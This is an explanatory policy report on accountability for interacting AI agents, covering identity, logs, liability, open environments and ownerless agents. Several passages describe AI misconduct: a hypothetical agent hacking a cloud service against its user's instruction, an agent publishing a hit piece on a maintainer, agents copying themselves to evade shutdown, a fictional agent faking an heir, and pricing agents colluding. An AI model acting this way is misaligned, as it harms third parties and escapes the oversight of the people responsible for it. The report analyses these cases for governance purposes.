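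An agent can identify itself without proving that it had permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for outsiders to verify whether they are dealing with an AI agent, whom it acts for, and whether that person allowed the specific action. Agents often log in as their owners, so websites cannot tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a digital pass that names both the user and the agent.

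This becomes harder when an agent hands part of its job to another agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely used delegation format records the whole chain of delegation in a form that others can check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in the chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

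Such schemes have advanced furthest in payments. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and the system returns a receipt. Visa has a protocol that proves an agent's identity to merchants. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that the merchant and the banks can each tell that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour less mature, likely in part because payments earn money and monitoring mostly does not.

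Investigators may also be able to trace an agent that carries no identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised body, such as the police, put an unusual reference code in something the agent will read. The body then asks model providers to search a few minutes of their logs for the code to find the customer's account. In tests, this worked almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide. If owners rewrite incoming messages to remove such codes, the signal can be hidden in information the agent needs for its task, so that removing it makes the agent less useful.

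This method depends on central actors, because the logs belong to the companies that host the models. It can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model privately, or one that stopped reading messages before anyone investigated.

### Logs that others can trust

A company that keeps its own record of what its agents did can alter it. Reid and colleagues would have each company digitally sign this record. The company could not later deny having vouched for it, though the signature would not prove that the record is true.

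Even an accurate log can be hard to interpret. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the best methods of one common type identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. In Du and Chen's system, every message between agents carries a signature and lists the earlier messages that prompted it. An investigator can then remove one message, run the sequence again and see whether the harm still occurs.

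The rerun is exact only if the investigator can reproduce the original conditions, including the model's weights. If the model runs on a provider's service, the rerun gives only a statistical estimate. Open-weight models, which are harder to supervise in use, may therefore be easier to examine afterwards.

Du and Chen's guarantees also assume that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. But two shops' pricing agents can keep the price of a kettle high just by monitoring each other's public prices, without exchanging any messages to record.

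### Pooled reports, shared tests and limits on speed

A pool of incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. Suppose a forged invoice fools 40 of the 100 insurers that share a model, and each of the 40 independently has a 5% chance of noticing. If all 40 report what they notice, there is a 60% chance that the pool receives at least two reports. If only 20 of them take part, the chance falls to 26%.

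The companies that deal with an agent can report on it too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes this as a way to learn about agents that people run on their own machines. It also suggests letting agents file reports, although they could flood the system with convincing false ones.

A shared test environment would let companies test their agents together before using them for real business. It could have revealed that the two driving models pulled over to opposite sides of the road. But the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented would form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and varying their instructions would add more cases. Organisers would therefore have to choose which combinations to test. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company without access to a shared environment build imitations of the agents it expects to meet. The results would then depend on how well the company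 guesses what others have built.

Rate limits would cap how many orders, payments or tool calls an agent can make in a given time. They can contain a malfunctioning agent, but an owner can get around them by running more agents. If each agent may place ten orders an hour, a hundred agents can place a thousand. The limit would have to apply to all of an owner's agents combined, which again requires reliable identifiers.

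A limit also doesn't help when many owners' agents each do the same thing once. Reid and colleagues describe consumers' agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier of, for example, energy. The rush leads that supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next one. No household switches often enough to reach a sensible limit. A mandatory delay before each switch would give suppliers and regulators time to respond.

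### A disputed purchase from order to refund claim

Suppose the furniture maker authorises its buying agent to spend up to $20,000 on hinges. On the second day of a three-day negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it orders 200 hinges at $70 each and pays $14,000. The supplier ships the hinges, and the furniture maker demands its money back. Reid and colleagues discuss a similar case involving server hardware.

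| Stage | Record | Who holds it | What is hard to establish without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | Each spending limit, when it changed, and which one the agent used | Furniture maker | Whether the agent broke its limit or never received the new one |
| First contact | The buying agent's identifier and the company behind it | Supplier and identity issuer | Whom the agent was acting for |
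| Negotiation | Messages between the agents | Both companies; OpenAI and Google for as long as they keep their logs | Whether one agent misled the other |
| Acceptance | Final terms, signed for both sides | Both companies | What quantity and price they agreed |
| Payment | Mandate, amount and time | Payment network and banks | Whether the payment matched the mandate |
| Delivery | Proof of delivery | Carrier and supplier | Whether the hinges arrived |

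If nobody can link the buying agent to the furniture maker, the supplier does not know whom to hold to the deal. Once that link is established, the most important record shows which spending limit the agent used when it accepted the deal. An investigator can use it to see that the furniture maker, or whoever built its agent, failed to make the agent check the limit again. If that record is missing, the furniture maker could claim that OpenAI's model had received the new limit and ignored it. OpenAI could refute this only if its log still existed and included any limit the agent had passed to the model.

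The furniture maker controls this record and might prefer to lose it. The law could respond by presuming that a company with no record was at fault. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, includes such presumptions among its ideas. IMDA had convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta.

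The furniture maker may have to keep the hinges even if the records are complete. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case in which a fault led B2C2's trading software to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court held the trades binding because B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. The software followed fixed rules, so it is unclear how the court would treat an AI agent that makes choices its programmer never considered.

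Checking the buying agent's mandate before accepting the order would have been better than any investigation. If the buying agent had needed to present an up-to-date mandate, the supplier's agent would have seen the $10,000 limit and refused the order. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before a transaction becomes final.

This dispute is simpler than most interaction harms because one side made an identifiable mistake. But when the two agents failed to agree because each used its own estimate of the hinges' value, complete records would have shown that both followed their instructions.

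### Who pays when blame is hard to divide

Joint liability lets a victim claim the full loss from any one of the companies responsible, which can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose the gym member whose attendance records reached an insurer pays $1,200 in extra premiums, and a court holds the gym, the fitness app, the data broker and the insurer equally responsible. If each company owed only its quarter and the broker had gone bankrupt, the member would be unable to recover $300. Under joint liability, the other three companies would cover the broker's share.

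The member still has to find out which companies were involved. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that claims against several developers are likely to fail without a record of what passed between their agents. California has barred developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but Srinivasan notes that the law has no rule for dividing liability when several companies' systems interact.

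Srinivasan therefore wants the law to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, and a verifiable link from each agent to its developer. One of Srinivasan's proposed liability rules would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise. That could work for a team of agents with a leader, but in the hinge negotiation neither agent coordinates the other.

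Better records also do not show how much each company should pay. Du and Chen grade each participant's involvement by how many decisions would have had to change to prevent the harm. In the earlier example, a market crashes when at least six of ten trading agents sell. If all ten sell, five would have had to hold back to prevent the crash, so each receives a grade of one fifth. These grades measure involvement and add up to two, so they cannot be used directly as shares of the payment. Du and Chen also treat a participant as culpable only if it broke a rule that applied to it, which protects a company if another agent used its harmless message as an excuse.

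Joint liability does not help a victim if no company did anything wrong. In the gym example, every transfer was lawful, so a court might find no fault to share. IMDA's group considered another such case, in which a user asks her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has told the agent to ask before doing anything drastic. The file with her details is unavailable because a cloud service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the service and exposes other customers' data. The group thought this harm could have happened even if every company in the supply chain had taken reasonable care. In that case, a victim suing for negligence would recover nothing.

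Strict liability would compensate those victims. The group discussed holding the model developer, the company that built the agent and the deployer liable together, with one paying first and later recovering money from the others. Members disagreed about whether this suited AI agents. It would spare victims a technical dispute, but it might discourage companies from offering agents at all, and it would treat careful developers the same as careless ones. Capping the payments or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses would reduce some of these effects.

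Compensation works only for harms that victims notice. A shopper who pays $2 too much for a kettle is unlikely to claim it back, even if the law doesn't require proof of fault. If the law makes the company best able to pay compensate victims first, that company will often be a large model provider, so a liability rule written for the whole supply chain could operate much like a duty on a central actor.

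### Small companies, privacy and free-riding

Most furniture makers have nobody who could build a tamper-evident log, but their software suppliers could build one into the agent and spread the cost over many customers. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting some duties to larger businesses or to agents that use dangerous tools. However, exemptions leave gaps in the records. If 80% of companies keep usable records, independently of each other, both sides of a purchase have them 64% of the time, and all four companies in the gym example have them only 41% of the time.

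A regulator also could not inspect every company that uses an agent. The EU's AI Office has struggled to find staff to supervise even a handful of model providers. Chan and colleagues propose relying instead on the services that agents need. If banks refused payments from agents without identifiers, owners would have a strong reason to get identifiers, though some agents could still pose as human visitors on ordinary websites. Chan and colleagues also suggest that courts or regulators consider compliance when deciding a user's liability, which would reward companies that follow the rules without anyone having to inspect them first.

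Privacy is a more serious objection, and exemptions do not resolve it. The log of an agent that handles someone's post, shopping and diary amounts to a record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues would give anyone investigating only as much access as they need. A researcher might receive summary statistics, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing a named person's records.

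They also point out that companies can monitor agents without storing what they see. This protects customers but hampers investigators. In 2024, Google's no-logging option for business customers kept records for only 72 hours. A dispute about hinges could easily begin weeks after such records had been deleted.

Voluntary schemes avoid some of these problems but encourage free-riding, since a shop that logs everything bears a cost that its rivals can escape. Certificates can even attract untrustworthy companies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a 2009 study in which websites with a well-known privacy certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Shops that collude on prices have a further reason to stay out, because they profit from the harm that their logs might reveal. Reid and colleagues conclude that controls against collusion need to be mandatory for everyone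 in a marketplace.

### How wider duties create new hubs

Many of these duties require someone to run a shared service. Identifiers need an issuer that other companies trust, and reports need an office to collect and compare them. Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted issuer of agent identities exists yet. They point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that issues free security certificates to websites, as the closest model. So a new organisation that runs such a service doesn't have to be one of the large AI companies.

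A central actor doesn't need to know much. An identity issuer has to know who owns a buying agent, but not what the agent bought. The custodian of a shared log could store only a fingerprint of each company's records, a short code that stops matching if anyone changes an entry. The companies would keep the full records and open them only in a dispute.

Such a hub would still be powerful. If suppliers deal only with registered agents, an issuer that wrongly cancels the furniture maker's registration stops it from buying hinges through its agent. A thief who gains access to the issuer could impersonate its customers, much as the intruder in Orange Spain's registry account published false routing records. Chan and colleagues also worry that users may feel forced to choose agents from certified providers, even if those providers collect too much data. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that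 companies running competing identity systems could refuse to recognise each other's agents to keep customers.

A draft bill that US Senator Mark Warner published on 29 June 2026 shows how the two approaches can overlap. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), the bill would let people appoint agents to deal with large online platforms on their behalf. Every provider of such agents, whatever its size, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It would also have to keep real-time records of what its agents did and show those records to the user. An agent could not pass its authority to someone else without the user's specific permission, and a provider that broke the rules could lose its registration.

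Under the draft, platforms with at least 50 million US customers would be hubs with a duty to give outside agents access on fair terms. The FTC's registry would also become a hub. The draft directs NIST, the US standards agency, to find or develop ways to verify an agent's authority and cancel it immediately. *AI Identity* suggests these are still missing in practice.

Warner's draft covers consumers' agents on large platforms, so it would not help with the hinge purchase, where both sides are companies. It gives the record to the user but apparently not to the company on the other side of the deal, so the two records might never be combined. As of 1 July, nobody had formally introduced the bill in Congress.

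### Three harms under each approach

Central duties are the natural starting point for the forged invoices, at least if the insurers use a hosted model. Duties on all participants help the provider find out about the fault sooner, and only they can get downloaded copies repaired. Under a combined scheme, insurers would report suspicious claims and register which model they use, while the provider would test the model, correct it and warn those who run their own copies.

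The gym member's case supports placing duties on every company. Every step in the chain is necessary, so any one of the four companies could prevent the harm by refusing, although reconstructing the chain requires records from all four. If each company independently had a 30% chance of recognising the problem and refusing, the chain would break 76% of the time. To recognise the problem, the companies would need the data to carry a tag showing where it came from and what the member had agreed to. A central register of approved brokers could make the tag harder to remove, because the insurer could refuse data from anyone else.

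Duties on every shop are a weak remedy for the high kettle prices on their own, because each shop holds only part of the evidence and gains from the high price. A marketplace can see all the prices on its own site and penalise sellers. It would learn more if shops had to keep records of how they set up their agents, because the set-up strongly affected prices in the experiments. Neither approach works well when the shops sell through their own websites, although a competition authority could still collect their public prices.

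The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements.

| Harm | Duties | Visibility | Control | Cost | Ease of evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Common-cause:** a hundred insurers' shared model accepts forged invoices | Hub | Fair for a hosted model; poor for downloaded copies | Strong for a hosted model; weak after download | Low for insurers; moderate for the provider | Easy if insurers can download a model |
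| | Ecosystem-wide | Good if most insurers report | Weak; each insurer must repair or replace its own agent | High, because a hundred insurers repeat the work | Moderate; insurers can fail to report |
| | Combination | Good | Strong for a hosted model; fair for copies whose owners act on warnings | Moderate | Harder, if insurers must register their models |
| **Compositional:** a gym member's records lead to a higher premium | Hub | Poor, unless one hub serves all four companies | Weak; the hub has no clear reason to step in | Moderate; high for privacy if hubs must read the traffic | Easy; companies can use different providers |
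| | Ecosystem-wide | Fair, if the data keeps its tag | Fairly strong; any one company can break the chain | High for small companies such as the gym | Moderate; a broker can remove the tag |
| | Combination | Fair to good | Strong, if the insurer must refuse untagged data | High | Harder; untagged data is difficult to sell |
| **Strategic:** two shops' agents keep the price of a kettle high | Hub | Good for a marketplace; poor for a model provider | Strong on the marketplace; weak elsewhere | Moderate, mostly for the marketplace | Moderate; shops can sell elsewhere |
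| | Ecosystem-wide | Poor; the shops hold the evidence | Weak; the shops profit from the harm | High, because every shop must keep records | Easy; the agents need not exchange messages |
| | Combination | Good on the marketplace; fair elsewhere | Strong on the marketplace; limited elsewhere | Moderate to high | Harder on the marketplace; still possible elsewhere |

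## Settings in which no central actor exists

A marketplace can penalise two shops whose agents keep the price of a kettle high. If the shops sell only through their own websites, there may be nobody to take on that duty. Five questions help to decide whether a plausible hub exists:

1. Can someone identify it?
2. Does enough of the harmful activity depend on it?
3. Can it see the relevant facts, or can someone else supply them?
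4. Can it act in time?
5. Can a court or regulator reach it?

The answers depend on the harm as well as the company. For the marketplace in the kettle case, the answer to all five questions is yes. In the hinge purchase, Google is easy to identify and sue, but the supplier can switch to another model the same day. A "no" to the third question is often the easiest to fix, because investigators can give the company the facts, as they did for the banks that closed spam sellers' accounts. Better information does not help if the activity can move elsewhere or nobody can enforce an order.

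### Open environments

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Example | Who can apply controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | The furniture maker's stock agent asks its buying agent to reorder hinges | The furniture maker |
| Federated governance | The buying agent meets a supplier's agent on a marketplace with agreed rules | Each company for its own agent; the marketplace for what passes between them |
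| Open environment | The buying agent finds an unknown seller's agent on the web | Each company for its own agent; anything more takes voluntary cooperation |

If the agents start placing absurd orders, the furniture maker can switch off both in the first tier. In the second, it can stop its own agent and ask the marketplace to suspend the other. In an open environment, it can stop only its own agent and may not know whether the seller is an AI agent or a person.

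Whether an agent operates in an open environment depends on where its company deploys it, not on how capable its model is. A regulator could therefore keep some agents out of the third tier by telling their owners to use approved marketplaces. For agents already in that tier, the second question usually has no good answer, because no single actor mediates between most of them.

Reid and colleagues expect several failures where no authority can convene the parties. The evidence for them varies widely.

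| Expected failure | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can issue identities that all agents must carry | Observed; existing schemes cover only those who join |
| One party poses as many | Partly observed; researchers could link Moltbook's 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people |
| Malicious instructions spread through shared tools | Observed in tests and some real incidents; a cascade across dozens of organisations is hypothetical |
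| A group develops abilities or goals that no member has | Early signs in laboratory experiments |
| A few agents capture the registries or reputation systems that others rely on | Conjecture, though more capable agents negotiated better deals in one experiment |
| Agents copy themselves and evade shutdown | Conjecture |
| Agents' messages become unreadable to people | Conjecture for deployed agents |

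The Moltbook figure shows that many people ran more than one agent, which is not in itself an attack. It would become one if an owner used a hundred agents to give the same seller a hundred good reviews.

Agents also show small signs of building their own infrastructure. In the AI Village, an experiment run by the organisation Sage, agents set up a public page where outside agents could contact them. They also registered in directories filled largely by other agents. This was harmless, but it shows how a directory could grow without anyone checking the entries.

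Stopping a fast-moving failure would be harder than it was in the flash crash, when one exchange could pause nearly all trading in a contract. Several registries, marketplaces and identity services might have to stop at once. Reid and colleagues find no forum where their operators could arrange this, and say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for halting a service that others relied on. A legislature could provide that protection in advance, even without a central actor.

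### Agents whose owners are out of reach

Many people run open-weight models on their own machines and leave those machines open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the company Censys, found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. They all used Ollama, a program for running models locally. Nearly half offered models that could call tools as well as produce text.

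Not all of these machines are agents, and 36% appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The researchers could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, and they describe nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The word "anonymous" may overstate the problem, since an unclassified network can still have an owner whom investigators could find.

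Regulators may also be able to identify a machine's host when they can't find its owner. Large cloud companies hosted 32% of the machines and could disconnect them. Another 32% were on home and telecoms networks, whose operators could quarantine customers as the internet provider did in the Mirai trial. But a little over 30% of the machines were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026), so Western regulators would often need foreign help.

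SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could shut down this whole network. But the machines relied heavily on three model families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, and 48% used the same compression format. A shared fault could affect a large share of them at once. This strengthens the case for testing models before release, although someone other than the model's developer might introduce a compression fault.

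A victim may not know whom to pursue. An agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the agent as "of unknown ownership". In mid-February 2026 its operator came forward, still anonymously, and called it a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator also switched between several AI models, which may have left each provider with only part of the record. One agent caused this harm, but finding the owners would be no easier if several agents had caused it together.

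Some developers deliberately give up control of their agents by putting them on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain and no single party can change. One such agent, tee_hee_he, had its passwords and wallet keys sealed inside a secure part of a processor. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) notes that no developer could act as the agent during the run, though the seal had a timed release.

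In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, agents hold their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens and create successors. An agent can have two "children" once its token reaches a set valuation. But people who own the token vote on what the children will be like, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), so humans still have some influence.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays for the agent's computing. At the second, the agent earns enough to pay for itself but stops if its host shuts it down. At the third, it copies itself to new hosts faster than anyone can remove the copies, and at the fourth it also adapts its own methods. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent at the fourth level. Blockchain agents at the time mostly earned money by issuing novelty cryptocurrencies,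 so a change in one platform's policy could ruin them. The paper identifies unreliable performance on long tasks as a central obstacle, but agents have improved considerably since the tests it cites.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that administrators can still shut down the server on which an agent runs, even if the agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet. However, according to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), agents can already buy computing with cryptocurrency from services such as Venice.ai without opening an account. If such a seller is within a court's jurisdiction, the court could order it to refuse payments from a particular wallet, though the agent might open another.

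Hosts can reduce the number of self-copying agents even if no single host can eliminate them. Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of starting another in a given week and hosts remove 10% of copies. The population then grows by 10% a week and doubles in a little over seven weeks. If hosts remove 25% instead, it shrinks by 5% a week. Qu and colleagues accept that central control can make such agents rarer, but not that it can prevent them altogether. Making them rarer is not enough if a single surviving agent can do serious damage.

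### Making the agent itself liable

If nobody can find the owner, a court could perhaps act against the agent itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving some agents a limited legal personality, with duties but not necessarily human rights. The proposal draws on maritime law, which lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

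An agent would register and might have to hold capital or insurance. A court could then seize its funds or cancel its registration, and registered businesses would refuse to deal with it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes a similar proposal, in which special legal entities for AI carry mandatory insurance. Insurance matters because an agent with $5,000 in its wallet can cause $1 million of damage.

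Requiring every agent to have a human owner is less simple than it seems, because the owner may die, hide behind anonymous companies or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores the problem through fiction. In the story, every blockchain agent must have a human owner and an heir. An agent gets around this rule by hiring people to pass identity checks, creating a false heir and in effect inheriting itself. The story is not evidence that this would happen, but a register of legally responsible agents would have the same weakness.

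Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and return under a new identity. A ship is expensive and must eventually enter a port, whereas a copy may cost very little and have no fixed location. They suggest permanent identities and deposits that an agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. They also want model providers to check agents' credentials and refuse service to those under sanction. Their remedy for agents without owners would therefore still rely partly on hubs, and an agent running on a downloaded model could avoid the providers' checks.

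Qu and colleagues also warn that full legal personality could become a "liability shield" for people who profit from an agent and leave it to take the blame. Hu and Fangting argue that personality would confirm an agent's separation from human responsibility instead of preventing it. The proposal comes from four Google DeepMind researchers, and Google could gain if liability moved from developers to agents.

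Qu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which authorities could freeze an agent's funds while anyone who materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it remained liable. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that Singapore's framework for AI agents keeps organisations accountable for their agents' behaviour. Legal personality would add most where an agent has assets and needs to trade openly but no owner can be found, and it would do little against an agent with no assets.

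### Harm from many lawful choices

Suppose the furniture maker replaces its purchasing clerk with the buying agent. This is lawful and may be sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if most companies, governments and cultural institutions make similar choices.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and states serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy and because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI takes over that work, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Companies that grow rich from AI could then use their money to influence politics and culture, making the change harder to reverse.

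In a hypothetical economy, wages make up 60% of national income and profits 40%, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. It collects 24% of national income, and a quarter of that revenue comes from profits. If wages fall to 30% of national income, it collects only 19.5%, and more than half of that comes from profits. The government then depends more on the owners of AI than on workers for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

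This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning. Each could do exactly what its owner asked, so testing them individually would reveal nothing wrong. The agents may not need to deal with each other, which makes this a borderline interaction harm.

The argument is about incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) challenges the mechanisms in this and a related scenario, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People have also found new work after past waves of automation, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work.

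Large AI companies would be poor choices to bear a duty to prevent disempowerment, even though they are identifiable, many employers depend on them, and courts can reach most of them. A provider sees the tasks that customers give its models, but not how those tasks affect wages, public revenue or elections. It also has no obvious moment to intervene. A general duty would leave a private company to decide which jobs people should keep, and that would itself give the company a great deal of power.

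Narrower duties on AI providers could still help. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of the economy and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Providers could supply some of these figures. They could also collect a tax on AI use, much as employers collect income tax, though the use of downloaded models would go untaxed. Elected governments would decide how to use the information and the money.

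The main remedies therefore lie outside AI law. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. Labour law could give staff a say before a company replaces them. Competition law could stop a few companies from taking over whole markets, and electoral law could limit what they spend on politics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly places much of the work downstream of AI developers, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs.

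These remedies can create new problems. If the government supports people who no longer work, they come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. A country that limits AI may also fall behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Rules without a ruler

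The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how some communities, such as farmers who share irrigation channels, manage a shared resource without a private owner or central state control. Leibo and colleagues recount her finding that institutions were more likely to succeed if they had sanctions ranging from mild to severe. Successful communities also tended to have clear membership, rules that suited local conditions and that users could help to change, monitors who answered to the users, and cheap ways to settle disputes. It also helped if the state recognised their right to organise.

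Ostrom helped popularise polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities govern parts of the same field. Reid and colleagues apply the idea to agents that voluntarily join identity registries and reputation systems run by different bodies. Internet routing shows that voluntary rules can spread when the check is simple and large networks adopt it.

Agents in open environments meet few of Ostrom's conditions. One person can register a hundred agents. Outsiders cannot watch a private negotiation, whereas farmers may notice if a neighbour takes too much water. An agent's owner can also avoid a small fine by starting again under another name, but a farmer who has to use the same channel next year has good reason to accept it. Reputation systems might help, but those that use language models to combine reports tend to overweight praise, according to research that Reid and colleagues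 cite.

Even a well-run community may harm outsiders. If shops monitored and punished one another effectively to keep kettle prices high, they would be running a successful cartel. Polycentric governance is therefore better suited to lost orders and false reviews, which hurt the participants, than to price collusion.

### Protecting those who deal with agents

A law could put duties on whoever receives an agent's request. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat unknown agents as potentially hostile. They can limit how much an outside agent can commit them to, strip hidden instructions out of data from outside tools, and restrict their own agents to narrow tasks. For example, the hinge supplier could let its agent quote only from a price list and require a person to approve orders above $5,000. This works even if nobody knows who sent the request.

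Refusing a suspicious request protects only against that request. Shambaugh kept the agent's code out of Matplotlib, but the agent still published its attack elsewhere. Shoppers who overpay for a kettle and the gym member whose premium rises receive no suspicious request to refuse. Narrow limits on a company's own agents also make those agents less useful, and a small firm may struggle to set the limits up.

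### Control points outside AI

Payment companies, domain registries and internet providers may be able to restrict an agent even if no AI company can. Hu and Fangting point out that issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, can freeze funds. Domain registries can take over web addresses, as they did against the Conficker worm.

An agent that publishes a false accusation on someone else's website may need neither a payment nor its own web address. Other agents can use cryptocurrency that no issuer can freeze. Payment records also do not establish who is responsible, a limit that *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) acknowledges for blockchain systems. Blocking also requires a recognisable target. A payment company can close a fraudster's account, but a slightly high price is not a good reason to block an ordinary kettle sale. If the company blocks the wrong account,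 an honest business may be unable to pay its staff.

### Bans on high-stakes use

Governments could forbid certain organisations to let AI agents make some decisions alone, such as disconnecting part of a power grid. In that case, the duty would fall on the grid operator, which a regulator can find and inspect. It could also protect against agents with unknown owners, because the operator's systems would reject the command without a person's approval.

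A ban does nothing about harms below its threshold, including small price increases and the gradual replacement of human workers. Criminals can also use agents for attacks that need nobody's approval. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. An organisation might keep a human approver in name only, for example by giving one person 500 requests to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than a minute for each.
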